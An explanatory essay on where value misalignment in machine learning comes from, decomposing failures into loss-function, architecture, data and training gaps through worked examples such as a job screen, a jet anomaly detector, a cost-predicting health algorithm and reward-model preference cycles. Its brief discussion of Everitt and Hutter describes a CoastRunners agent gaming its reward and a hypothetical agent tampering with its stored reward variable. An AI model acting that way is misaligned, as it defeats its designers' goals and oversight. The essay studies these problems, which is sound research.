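# Value misalignment in machine learning when the loss function is not at fault

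## What goes into a trained system besides the loss function

Value alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue what people value. The worry goes back at least to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who use a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they want. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes Wiener and calls the danger a failure of value alignment, in which people may unintentionally give machines objectives that don't perfectly match their own. In a Quanta Magazine interview, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he describes a system that is extremely good at optimising a utility function, a formula that gives better outcomes higher numbers, when the function "isn't quite right". Russell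 and Peter Norvig write in their textbook that the objectives put into machine learning systems must be aligned with human values.

Read literally, that definition puts the whole problem in the objective. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (LaCroix, 2022) even equates a system's "values" with its objective function. *The Epistemic Alignment Problem of Machine Learning* (Boge, 2026) also starts with the objective. Because most machine learning minimizes its objective rather than maximizing it, Boge takes the objective to be a loss function, the formula that scores how far a system's output is from the desired output. He then notes that misalignment can arise in other ways. Architectural constraints may make the objective impossible to achieve, or the system may inherit a biased distribution from its training data. Boge gives one example, the COMPAS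 software for predicting reoffending, and then returns to loss functions.

Training itself can also go wrong. Russell's *If We Succeed* (2022) mentions that deep learning systems are susceptible to spurious regularities, patterns that hold in the training examples but fail elsewhere. A system that relies on such a pattern can have a very low loss throughout training and still do the wrong thing afterwards. Examining the parts of a trained system helps explain how these failures can happen under a correct loss function.

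### A screen for job applications

Suppose a firm receives more applications than its recruiters can read and wants a program to decide whom to interview. This invented example is far simpler than a real screening system, so that a reader can check every number by hand. The application form has two boxes, one for a relevant degree and one for relevant work experience. The firm wants to interview everyone who ticks at least one. This is the target, meaning the behaviour people want from the system, whether or not any training run can produce it.

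The firm gives a learning algorithm its past applications, each labelled 1 if recruiters invited the applicant and 0 if they did not. The algorithm returns a function that scores new applications, so nobody writes the screening rule by hand. This is called supervised learning, and the labelled applications are the training data. They come from a population called the training distribution, P. The intended distribution, Q, consists of the applications the function will score, labelled as the firm would want. In both distributions, a quarter of applicants have neither a degree nor experience, a quarter have only the degree, a quarter have only the experience, and a quarter have both. P and Q differ in their labels. In P, the labels reflect the choices of past recruiters, who invited everyone with a degree and nobody without one, however experienced.

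The firm's loss function is the squared difference between score and label. A score of 0.75 for someone whose label is 1 gives a loss of 0.25 squared, or 0.0625. L_P and L_Q are the averages of this loss over P and over Q. The formula is sound because, with the firm's own labels, only a screen that does what the firm wants has zero loss. People disagree about whether labels are also part of the objective, but the loss function itself is only the formula.

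The architecture is the fixed structure of the model. Here it is a weighted sum:

score = a + b × degree + c × experience

where degree and experience are 1 for a ticked box and 0 for an empty one. The numbers a, b and c are the parameters, which training adjusts. Each setting of them yields one function, and the architecture determines the whole set of functions, F, that some setting yields. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, define the set for a neural network in the same way. A target is expressible if it belongs to F, and this one does not. To give 0 to applicants with neither qualification and 1 to those with exactly one, a must be 0 and b and c must both be 1, and then anyone with both gets a score of 2.

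Training searches for parameters with a small loss, usually by some form of gradient descent. The method works out how steeply the loss changes with each parameter and moves every parameter a little way downhill, then repeats. Bottou and Bousquet (2007), in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, write one step as

w(t+1) = w(t) − η ∂C/∂w

where w is the list of parameters, C the average loss on the training examples and η the size of the step. Suppose the firm has enough records to mirror P exactly. The screen starts with a, b and c at 0, so it scores everyone 0, and its loss on the past records is 0.5. The slopes of the loss are −1, −1 and −0.5. With η at 0.5 the parameters become 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, and the loss falls to 0.219. A second step brings them to 0.125, 0.4375 and 0, with a loss of 0.104. If training continues, a and c settle at 0 and b at 1, and the loss vanishes. The finished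 screen looks at the degree and nothing else, which is just what the recruiters did.

### Networks, pretraining and reward models

Larger systems have the same ingredients. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple connected units, and its parameters are mostly weights, the strengths of those connections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the first layers of an image model might detect edges and the deeper ones faces. Training, rather than a programmer, produces these features. Most leading general-purpose models use an architecture called the transformer, whose attention mechanism emphasizes the parts of the input most relevant to the task.

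The firm might build its second screen on a language model, a network that produces text, and have it write a short assessment of each applicant. Such a model goes through several rounds of training, each with its own data and loss function. The first is pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The resulting model is good at continuing text but is not yet much of an assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts a strong pretrained model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model answers George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders.

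Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on data closer to its intended use. Lambert describes three kinds. Instruction fine-tuning teaches the model to follow requests and to answer in the right format. Preference fine-tuning adjusts its answers to human judgements of quality. A newer kind uses reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model tries out answers, and training reinforces those that earn a reward.

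Nobody can write down a formula for a good assessment of a job applicant, but a recruiter can read two and say which is better. Developers use such comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each response a score. If r_c is the score of the response the recruiter chose and r_r that of the one rejected, the model's probability for the recruiter's choice is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_c − r_r))

and the loss is minus the logarithm of this probability. Equal scores mean a probability of one half and a loss of 0.69. When the chosen response scores two points higher, the loss is 0.13; when it scores two points lower, 2.13. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. The score is a scalar reward, a single number, so all responses to a request fall into one order. The language model then writes new assessments, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning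 shifts the language model's parameters towards whatever scores well.

Labellers compare answers under instructions and time pressure, and reasonable people disagree about which answer is better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a labeller may prefer a confident answer that is wrong. A reward model is itself a trained system, so it can fall short of what the people who recruited the labellers want because of its own architecture, data or training. Its errors then enter the language model's objective.

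### Dividing the shortfall into three gaps

For the simple screen, comparing four functions on the intended distribution Q shows exactly how much of the failure comes from each ingredient.

- f* is the best function of all on Q. Here it is the firm's own rule, with a loss of 0.
- f_F is the best function on Q that the architecture allows. Its parameters are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.5, and its loss on Q is 0.0625.
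- f_FP is the best function on P that the architecture allows. It scores the degree alone. On Q it gives 0 to the quarter of applicants who have only experience, so its loss there is 0.25.
- f_hat is the function that training returned.

The shortfall of the trained screen is L_Q(f_hat) − L_Q(f*), and it splits into an architecture gap, a data gap and a training gap:

L_Q(f_hat) − L_Q(f*) = ( L_Q(f_F) − L_Q(f*) ) + ( L_Q(f_FP) − L_Q(f_F) ) + ( L_Q(f_hat) − L_Q(f_FP) )

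The equation is exact because each intermediate loss is added once and subtracted once. The architecture gap, 0.0625, is the loss from using a weighted sum for a rule that no weighted sum can express. Better records would not reduce it. The data gap, 0.1875, is the additional loss from fitting that sum as well as possible to what the recruiters did rather than to what the firm wants. The training gap depends on when the firm stops training.

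| | After one step | After two steps | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on past records, L_P | 0.219 | 0.104 | 0 |
| Loss on intended cases, L_Q | 0.094 | 0.291 | 0.250 |
| Architecture gap | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Data gap | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Training gap | −0.156 | 0.041 | 0 |

After one step the training gap is negative, because the screen has not yet fitted the records closely enough to reproduce the recruiters' habit and still gives 0.75 to applicants who have only experience. One step later it gives them 0.125. The loss on past records halves between the two steps, so someone who watched only that loss would see steady progress while the screen became three times worse at its job. The other gaps cannot be negative, because no function does better than f* on Q, and f_FP is in F, so it cannot do better than f_F there.

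Learning theory has long split error in this way. Bottou and Bousquet work with a single distribution, as if P and Q were the same, and obtain an exact sum of an approximation error (the architecture gap), an estimation error from having only finitely many examples, and an optimisation error from stopping the search early. The training gap includes both estimation and optimisation error. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (2023) uses the same cancelling sum for a single population. *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (2024) provides a precedent for the data gap. It treats linear models and has a separate term for the distance between the best parameters on the training population and those on the intended one. Jiao and colleagues instead add up worst-case errors to get an upper bound. This is the right tool for a guarantee, but the firm cannot use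 it to determine how much each cause contributed to its shortfall.

The gaps depend on one another. Suppose the recruiters had labelled every application correctly, but only 10% of the records came from people with both qualifications and 30% from each of the other groups. The best weighted sum for those records has a loss of 0.083 on Q, which leaves a data gap of 0.021. Adding a fourth parameter that applies only to applicants with both qualifications lets the architecture express the firm's rule, and both the architecture gap and the data gap disappear. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) proves a much more general result for cases where the mix of inputs changes but the correct labels do not. If the architecture can express the true relation, then under fairly mild conditions no method beats ordinary fitting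 to the training data by more than a constant factor. If it cannot, ordinary fitting is no longer the best choice, and in certain cases the optimal method gives extra weight to the kinds of example that are more common in Q.

f_FP also need not be unique. Bottou and Bousquet assume unique minimisers "for simplicity", but the assumption can matter a great deal in practice. If all past applicants had either both qualifications or neither, and the labels were right, a screen that scores the degree alone would fit the records perfectly. So would one that scores experience alone, or one that gives each half the weight. On Q, the even split has a loss of 0.125, while each single-qualification screen has a loss of 0.25. Gradient descent from zero ends at the even split, because the two qualifications always occur together in the records and their parameters therefore receive the same updates. A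 run that starts with all the weight on the degree, perhaps left over from earlier training, has zero training loss from the outset, so its parameters never change.

Whether the firm should blame the data or the training for that degree-only screen depends on which function is used as f_FP. If f_FP is the degree-only function, the data gap is 0.1875 and the training gap is zero. If f_FP is the even split, the data gap is 0.0625 and the training gap is 0.125. The total is 0.1875 either way, and only a convention can settle how to divide it. A sensible convention is to let f_FP be whichever of the equally good fits does best on Q. The training gap then includes the harm that a luckier choice among those fits would have avoided.

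Nobody can compute f_F or f_FP for a large network, so investigators have to estimate the gaps by experiment, for instance by changing the data while holding the architecture fixed. Every term in the equation also takes the loss function as given. If the firm had chosen a formula that counted only the recruiters' hours saved, a screen that rejected every applicant could have all three gaps equal to zero.

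## Ruling out the loss function

The three gaps measure how far a trained screen falls short of f*, the function with the lowest loss on the intended distribution Q. They don't show whether people would want f* itself, so an investigation should start by checking that. Training would produce f* if it had unlimited data from Q, all labelled as people would want, a model that could compute any function, and a search that always found the lowest loss. If f* is not the function people want, the loss function is at fault, and there is little point in examining the architecture, the data or the training before replacing the loss function.

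The job screen's squared difference passes this ideal-data test, while a formula that counts only the recruiters' hours saved fails it. Other failures are harder to see. Suppose the firm also wants to know how likely applicants are to accept an offer, and that 30% of applicants with both qualifications accept. Each label is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a refusal. If the model gives this group a score of s, the average squared difference is 0.3(1 − s)² + 0.7s², which is smallest at s = 0.3, the correct score. The average absolute difference is 0.3(1 − s) + 0.7s, or 0.3 + 0.4s, which is smallest at s = 0. Even with unlimited and perfectly accurate records, minimizing the absolute difference produces a model that gives these applicants no chance of accepting.

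Nobody can run the test, but an engineer can show on paper that a loss function fails it by finding one function that has a very low loss and that people would reject. Hubinger (2020) uses nearly the same test in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* to define outer alignment, the match between an objective and what people intend. He requires that *all* models that perform optimally on the objective, given perfect training and infinite data, be aligned with people's intentions. Readers of the post asked which distribution the infinite data came from, and one pointed out that a model could score perfectly on any finite set of examples by memorising the answers. Hubinger replied that the model must have the lowest possible loss on every input it ever receives, including after deployment.

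Drawing the data from Q has the same effect. The frequency of each kind of input doesn't matter, as long as every kind occurs, because a model that can compute anything can handle each input separately. The test is less clear for systems that act in the world and learn from reward. Hubinger concedes that a reward function may not be well defined over the whole world, and that the concept of outer alignment then starts to break down.

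Whether the loss function is at fault also depends on what the researcher wants from the model. Boge discusses AlphaFold2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence of amino acids. The main part of its loss function measures the distance between atoms in the predicted and true structures. With unlimited data, the function that minimised the loss would get every structure right. That would satisfy a biologist who wants structures, but one who wants to understand how a protein folds would still lack an explanation, because no part of the loss rewards information about the mechanism. This case doesn't worry Boge much. He argues that AlphaFold2 still produces knowledge, that its objective suits the narrower task of predicting structures, and that it may have learned something relevant to the mechanism anyway. He worries more about researchers who unknowingly choose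 an unsuitable objective, and gives an example from particle physics.

### A jet detector that fails when the roles are swapped

Particle collisions produce jets, narrow sprays of particles, and physicists want to find unusual ones that might be signs of unknown physics. One tool is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. If the network trains only on ordinary jets, it should rebuild those well and unfamiliar jets badly. Its loss can then also serve as a score for how unusual a jet is.

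Finke, Krämer and colleagues (2021), in *Autoencoders for unsupervised anomaly detection in high energy physics*, tested this idea on two kinds of simulated jet. QCD jets start from a light quark or a gluon, and most of their energy usually lies near the centre. Top jets come from the decay of a top quark and have three prongs. Each jet was represented by an image of 40 by 40 pixels, which the network compressed into 32 numbers. The physicists trained the network on 100,000 images of one kind and tested it on 40,000 of each.

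After training on QCD jets, the network gave a randomly chosen top jet a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen QCD jet 91.2% of the time. Finke and colleagues then trained on top jets instead and treated QCD jets as the anomalies. The QCD jet scored higher only 36.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Training on top jets did make the network better at rebuilding them, but it rebuilt QCD jets even better because they were so much simpler.

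Squared error helps explain why. In an image with half its intensity in one pixel and the rest spread over fifty pixels of 0.01 each, rebuilding the bright pixel as 0.4 instead of 0.5 adds 0.01 to the total squared error. Leaving out all fifty dim pixels adds only 0.005. In one typical example, after about 100 passes through the training images, the network rebuilt the four brightest pixels very well but still left out most of the dimmer ones. The simpler an image is, the less error this leaves, whichever kind of jet the network trained on.

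Boge writes that Finke and colleagues traced the failure to the loss function. Their experiments only partly support this. They tried a new loss that blurs the original and the rebuilt image before comparing them, so that a slightly misplaced pixel adds less to the loss. They also tried brightening the dim pixels, for instance by taking the fourth root of every intensity. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the anomaly had the higher score, averaged over four networks.

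| Images | Loss | Top jets as anomalies | QCD jets as anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Squared error | 91.2 | 36.5 |
| Original | Squared error after blurring | 92.8 | 48.6 |
| Fourth root | Squared error | 74.4 | 68.6 |
| Fourth root | Squared error after blurring | 58.9 | 67.6 |

The new loss alone raised the result on the swapped task by 12 points, leaving it just below chance. Changing the images raised it by 32 points but lowered the result on the original task by 17 points. Even then, the network was no better at finding QCD jets than a detector that only counts non-zero pixels.

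The ideal-data test is more conclusive than these experiments. A function that copies every image exactly has zero loss, and it gives every jet, however strange, a score of zero. As Finke and colleagues note, a perfect autoencoder would be useless as a detector. Blurring doesn't help, because an exact copy still has zero loss. Absolute error, which *Autoencoders for Semivisible Jet Detection* (2021) adopted because it did best on that study's benchmarks, has the same defect. The underlying mistake is to train a network to copy when physicists want it to detect. Squared error only affects which jets an imperfect copier gets wrong. An engineer who blamed the architecture and widened the 32-number bottleneck could make the network worse at detection by making it better at copying.

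A loss function that fails the test can still train a useful system, as the 91.2% shows. Alex Turner has criticised the strategy of capturing what people want very closely in a loss function and then getting an AI to care only about that. CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023) reports his view that each step involves an unnecessary difficulty or assumption. He may be right that a loss needn't be perfect, but when it fails the test, good behaviour depends on the architecture, data or training making up for the fault. In the jet detector, the bottleneck and the simplicity of QCD jets made up for it until the roles changed.

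### A health-care algorithm that predicts cost

Many US health systems use commercial algorithms to choose which patients with complex needs get extra nursing and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used one in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. They had the algorithm's scores and the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of risk. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same help.

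The algorithm did not use race as an input. It was trained to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year, and it did so about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. This suggests that the problem was not too few Black patients in the training data, or poorer records of their illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues could check this because, unusually for outside researchers, they knew what the algorithm had learned to predict.

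But cost was a poor stand-in for need. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average. Obermeyer and colleagues point to poverty, which makes care harder to get even with insurance, and to discrimination and distrust between patients and doctors. An accurate forecast of cost therefore understates how ill Black patients are. More records of the same kind would make the forecast more accurate but would not correct this.

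To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models on two-thirds of their data, changing only what each model predicted. They then looked at the patients above the 97th percentile in the remaining third.

| What the model predicts | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
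| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The model became worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding ill ones. The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the original analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined health with cost, leaving the rest of the system unchanged. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

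Even with unlimited and perfectly accurate cost records, the manufacturer's best possible model would have sent help to the wrong patients, so the project could not have succeeded as designed. But the formula that compared predictions with labels was not necessarily at fault. If the labels had measured need, the same formula could have rewarded a model for finding the neediest patients. Obermeyer and colleagues say that fixing the problem requires no new way of fitting the algorithm, only a change in the data, "specifically, the labels we give it". However, the designers deliberately chose cost as the label when they decided what the algorithm was for, so one could equally say that they gave it the wrong objective.

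### Where the loss function ends

Researchers disagree about which of these descriptions is better, and the choice affects what an engineer would try first. The most familiar classification comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper covers trained models that are themselves optimisers, which means they search possible actions or plans for those that do best by some internal objective. For such models, outer alignment is the problem of matching the loss function to what the programmers intend. Inner alignment is the problem of matching the model's internal objective to the loss function.

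"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent that is rewarded for reaching the door in a maze. Every door it meets in training is red. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might go to the doors or to the red objects. Going to the red objects is an inner alignment failure, and an example of goal misgeneralisation. The reward was right, so rewriting it wouldn't fix the problem. An engineer would have to change which objective the agent learns, or prevent it from becoming an optimiser at all.

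Inner alignment applies only to systems that run a search of their own. The job screen adds up two weighted boxes without searching, so the term does not apply to it, however badly it treats applicants without degrees. Because the definition is so narrow, Hubinger's later post adds a broader category, objective robustness, which also covers systems that behave as if they were pursuing the wrong goal but run no search.

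John Wentworth argued in *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* that the training environment is part of the outer objective. If the agent that prefers red objects does as well as possible in training, then a bad agent can maximize the training objective, which is an outer failure. If it does not, the search has failed to find the best agent. On this view, the engineer should repair the objective by putting blue doors in the training mazes.

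A commenter objected that training can never reproduce every situation a system will meet, so nearly every failure after deployment would count as outer misalignment. Wentworth replied that a training procedure can still be robust to the changes people care about. He later revised his argument to separate failure to generalise from the choice of objective. The revised version holds that outer alignment, full optimisation and the absence of generalisation error together guarantee alignment. This is close to treating the loss, the data and the training as separate causes, although it has no separate term for the architecture. Both sides could agree that including blue doors in training would help, but an engineer told only that the objective is wrong may start by rewriting a reward that was already correct.

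Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, propose a more detailed inspection for agents that learn from reward. They draw a graph of everything that connects the agent's actions to its reward. For each function in the graph, they ask whether the designers could have specified it wrongly and whether anything could mislead or modify it. For each signal, they ask whether it could be misleading and whether the agent could tamper with it. For instance, an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners collected more points by circling and crashing than by racing, so its reward function needed rewriting. In a hypothetical case, an agent that maintains a computer system discovers the variable that stores its reward and changes it. The reward function may be sound in this case, and the engineer should instead remove the agent's incentive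 or ability to tamper.

Everitt and Hutter also prove an inequality:

true value ≥ intelligence − misalignment

True value is what the agent's behaviour is worth to its designer. Intelligence is how well the agent scores on its own utility function in its actual environment, and misalignment is the expected difference between that utility function and the designer's. Under these definitions, if an architecture is too limited to carry out the designer's wishes, the lost value counts as a lack of intelligence. Boge instead counts architectural limits among the causes of misalignment, but on both accounts the engineer needs a different architecture.

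*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) describes value alignment problems along three axes. The objectives axis concerns whether the formal objective captures the real one. The information axis concerns what people can observe and check about the system. The principals axis concerns whose interests it serves. Biased data can fall on more than one axis. LaCroix first treats arrest records used in crime-prediction software as a poor proxy for crime, which is a fault of objectives, and later treats biased data collection as a fault of information that then distorts the objective. LaCroix expects the axes to interact, so the two passages need not conflict, but the first suggests finding a better measure of crime, while the second suggests finding out how the police produced the records.

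The principals axis shows that the ideal-data test assumes people agree on what they want. Obermeyer and colleagues call predicting cost reasonable in one respect, because the programme existed partly to save money. An insurer interested only in spending might be happy with a perfect cost forecast, but a patient turned away because people like her receive less care would not be. Someone has to decide whose wishes set the target before anyone can apply the test, and changing the formula or the data cannot replace that decision.

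From here on, "loss function" means only the scoring formula, and examples and labels count as data. This division is close to Boge's. It is useful because an engineer can usually change one and hold the other fixed, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they gave otherwise identical models different labels. By this definition, the jet detector has a faulty loss function, whereas the health-care algorithm has faulty data, even though its records of cost were accurate and its designers chose them. Anyone checking a loss function should therefore also ask how useful a perfect prediction of the label would be, because cleaning the data cannot turn a record of cost into a record of need.

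The loss function can't always be cleanly separated from the data. For example, taking the fourth root of every pixel changes both the autoencoder's input and how much each pixel contributes to its loss. Systems with a reward model need a separate test for each stage of training. If the reward model gives high scores to confident wrong answers, the language model's objective fails the test, even when the reward model's loss function passes it.

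## Testing whether the architecture can express the target

Once the loss function has passed the ideal-data test, an engineer should check whether the architecture can express the target. If no setting of its parameters produces the target, more data and longer training cannot help, so this check should come first. Failed training runs are weak evidence that no such setting exists, because the search may have missed one. A proof is conclusive, and it usually works by finding a property that every function in the architecture's set F has and the target lacks.

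### A feature with opposite meanings in two groups

Suppose 90% of the applicants to a training programme belong to group A and 10% to group B, and half of each group has some yes/no feature. In group A, the applicants with the feature go on to succeed and the others fail. In group B it is the other way round. A linear classifier takes the feature and the group as separate inputs:

score = a + b × feature + c × group

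Here group is 0 for A and 1 for B, and the classifier predicts success when the score is above zero. To judge everyone correctly, it must meet four conditions:

- a + b > 0, for members of A with the feature
- a ≤ 0, for members of A without it
- a + b + c ≤ 0, for members of B with the feature
- a + c > 0, for members of B without it

Adding the first and last conditions gives 2a + b + c > 0. Adding the other two gives 2a + b + c ≤ 0, so the four conditions cannot all hold. The feature changes the score by b in both groups, but matching the target requires raising the score in one group and lowering it in the other. The contradiction does not depend on how many applicants there are of each kind, so extra records from group B would not help.

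The classifier can meet any three of the conditions. It makes the fewest mistakes when it misclassifies one half of group B, and that half makes up 5% of all applicants. With a = −0.5, b = 1 and c = 1, it predicts success for everyone in group B. With c = −1 instead, it predicts failure for all of them. Both versions are 95% accurate overall, so overall accuracy gives no reason to prefer either, but the choice matters a great deal to applicants from group B.

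Training may not reach 95%. If the labels are 1 and 0 and the loss is squared error, the best linear score is 0.1 + 0.8 × feature for both groups. With a cut-off of one half, this classifier labels everyone in group A correctly and everyone in group B incorrectly. Squared error still passes the ideal-data test, but when the architecture cannot express the target, the loss function also affects which imperfect classifier training produces.

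A fourth term, d × feature × group, removes the error. With a = −0.5, b = 1, c = 1 and d = −2, the score is 0.5 for everyone who will succeed and −0.5 for everyone who will fail.

Whether a target is expressible also depends on how people use the output. The job screen's weighted sum could not produce the firm's exact labels of 0 and 1, but its best version scores the four kinds of applicant 0.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 1.25. A firm that interviews everyone scoring above 0.5 therefore applies its own rule perfectly. No cut-off fixes the two-group classifier, because moving the cut-off has the same effect as changing a.

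### Raters whose preferences form a cycle

A similar proof applies to reward models. Suppose a third of the raters rank three responses in the order y1, y2, y3, another third in the order y2, y3, y1, and the rest in the order y3, y1, y2. Then two thirds prefer y1 to y2, two thirds prefer y2 to y3, and two thirds prefer y3 to y1. Each rater's preferences are consistent, but the majority preferences form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle.

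A reward model predicts a preference from the difference between two scores. To predict that two thirds of raters prefer y1 to y2, it needs a difference equal to the log-odds, log(2/3 ÷ 1/3), which is log 2 or about 0.69. Predicting the same majority for y2 over y3 and for y3 over y1 requires the same difference each time, so the three differences must add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08. But (r1 − r2) + (r2 − r3) + (r3 − r1) is zero for any three numbers, so no set of scores can give all three predictions. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) use this case to introduce their analysis in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*.

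A scalar reward fits these comparisons best when it gives all three responses the same score. Raising y1's score slightly improves the fit to the first comparison and worsens the fit to the third by the same amount, and because the loss is convex, larger changes increase the average loss. With equal scores, the average loss is 0.693. A model that could give each comparison its own probability would predict two thirds each time and reach 0.637. Although the difference is only 0.057, a language model trained on the constant reward gets no guidance about which of the three responses to give, even though the raters had clear preferences on every pair.

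### What richer features change

A typical reward model uses a pretrained language model to turn the prompt and response into a list of numbers, called features or an embedding, and a small final layer to turn these into a score. Two responses with identical features must therefore get identical scores, even if the target scores them differently. Dong and colleagues separate this way for the architecture to fail from the problem of cycles.

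For each pair of responses, let p be the share of raters who prefer the first. Let p̃ be the average of p over all the pairs with the same features as this one, and let q be the reward model's prediction. The extra loss from predicting y when the true share is x is

D(x, y) = x log(x/y) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − y))

and the reward model's loss exceeds the lowest attainable loss by exactly

average of D(p, p̃) + average of D(p̃, q)

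The first term, the embedding loss, comes from treating different responses as the same. The second, the agreement cost, remains when no single set of scores fits the preferences that the features still capture.

In the three-response cycle, features that distinguish all the responses have an embedding loss of zero and an agreement cost of 0.057. If y1 and y3 instead have the same features, their comparisons with y2 are merged. Two thirds of raters prefer y1 to y2 and one third prefer y3 to y2, so the average is one half. The merged data contain no preferences, and a constant reward fits them perfectly. The agreement cost is then zero and the embedding loss is 0.057. Richer features therefore move the loss from the embedding term to the agreement term without reducing the total.

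In general, adding features cannot increase the embedding loss if the old distinctions remain, but it can increase the agreement cost, because it separates comparisons that used to cancel out and exposes the cycles among them. Dong and colleagues prove that the agreement cost is at least one eighteenth of a weighted average of the squared cycle sums. A cycle sum is the total of the required log-odds around three responses. The cycle sum above was 3 log 2, and every cycle sum is zero for preferences that a scalar reward fits exactly.

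Dong and colleagues tested the split on synthetic data and three real datasets: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of kinds of sushi) and MT-Bench (human judgements of chatbot dialogues). As the number of feature dimensions grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. On the synthetic data, Jester and Sushi, their total was often lowest at an intermediate dimension. For MT-Bench, they write only that this "may be" the case.

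If richer features only add distinctions, as the main argument assumes, they cannot make an architecture less able to express what raters want. A reward that ignores the additions is still available, so the lowest possible total loss cannot rise. Where the measured total did rise, the scores were probably not the best ones available. Dong and colleagues fitted the reward model's scores by gradient descent, which can stop short of the minimum. In their other tests, they took the rewards implied by a fixed language model and averaged them within each group of merged responses, without refitting. An engineer who sees the loss rise after enriching the features should therefore check the fit before making the features coarser again.

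Those other tests involved direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. This method still has the problem with cycles. In its loss, the reward for a response is the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability for that response to the original model's. Each response still gets a single number, so the differences in reward around a cycle still sum to zero.

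### How often cycles occur

A reward model that gets the exact percentages wrong might still rank the responses correctly. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, therefore consider the weaker requirement that a reward model give the higher score to whichever of two responses the majority prefers. They prove that, if there are no ties, some reward model meets this requirement if and only if the preferences contain no Condorcet cycle.

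For three responses, cycles are uncommon. Liu and colleagues drew the shares of raters holding each of the six possible rankings at random, and about 6% of the draws produced a cycle. With many responses, cycles are nearly certain. If at least three labellers each rank n responses in a random order, the probability of a cycle is at least

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

for some positive constants c₁ and c₂. The same form of bound holds when some responses are more likely than others to rank highly. In this Luce model, every response has a positive weight, and a labeller builds a ranking by repeatedly drawing one of the remaining responses with probability proportional to its weight. The weights must stay within fixed limits, and the constants then depend on those limits and on the number of labellers.

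Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models are fundamentally unable to capture human preferences fully. The Luce model supports this less than it seems to. Under that model, the chance that a new labeller prefers a response with weight w to one with weight v is w/(w + v), which is exactly what a reward equal to the logarithm of the weight predicts. The cycles come from chance disagreements within a particular panel. A scalar reward is therefore perfectly adequate if the target is to predict what people drawn from the same population prefer, but not if the target is to follow that panel's majority on every pair. In the example with three equal camps, by contrast, the cycle persists however many raters the developers recruit. Liu and colleagues note that researchers have found cyclic preferences in real data too, so developers would have to look for such cycles in their own raters.

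A cycle may also be harmless. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, three responses form a cycle, but small majorities prefer a fourth to each of them. No reward can rank all four correctly, but a reward can still rank the fourth highest, which may be enough for a chatbot.

### Rewards that break rules of fair voting

Reward models can fail even when majority preferences contain no cycles. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) compares linear rewards, which are weighted sums of fixed features, with principles from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires the scores to agree with the majority on every pair when there is no cycle.

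In one example, three responses, a, b and c, have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2 respectively. A linear reward multiplies the feature by a number θ, so it can produce only two of the six possible rankings, a > b > c and c > b > a. If the feature were answer length and every rater preferred the medium-length answer, a linear reward could never rank that answer first, but a table with a separate score for each response could.

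The proof resembles the one for the two groups. Ranking b above c requires −θ > 0, and ranking c above a requires 2θ > 0. Adding twice the first condition to the second gives 0 > 0, which is impossible. For linear models, whenever no weights can meet a set of such conditions, some combination of the conditions gives the same contradiction, and linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find it.

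Nasipuri and colleagues use linear programming to measure how far a linear reward falls short of satisfying the voting principles. They allow a separate adjustment, or slack, to each response's score and compute the smallest total slack needed to satisfy the principles by a chosen margin. Zero slack proves that a linear reward is enough, but positive slack is inconclusive because a linear reward might still satisfy the principles by a smaller margin.

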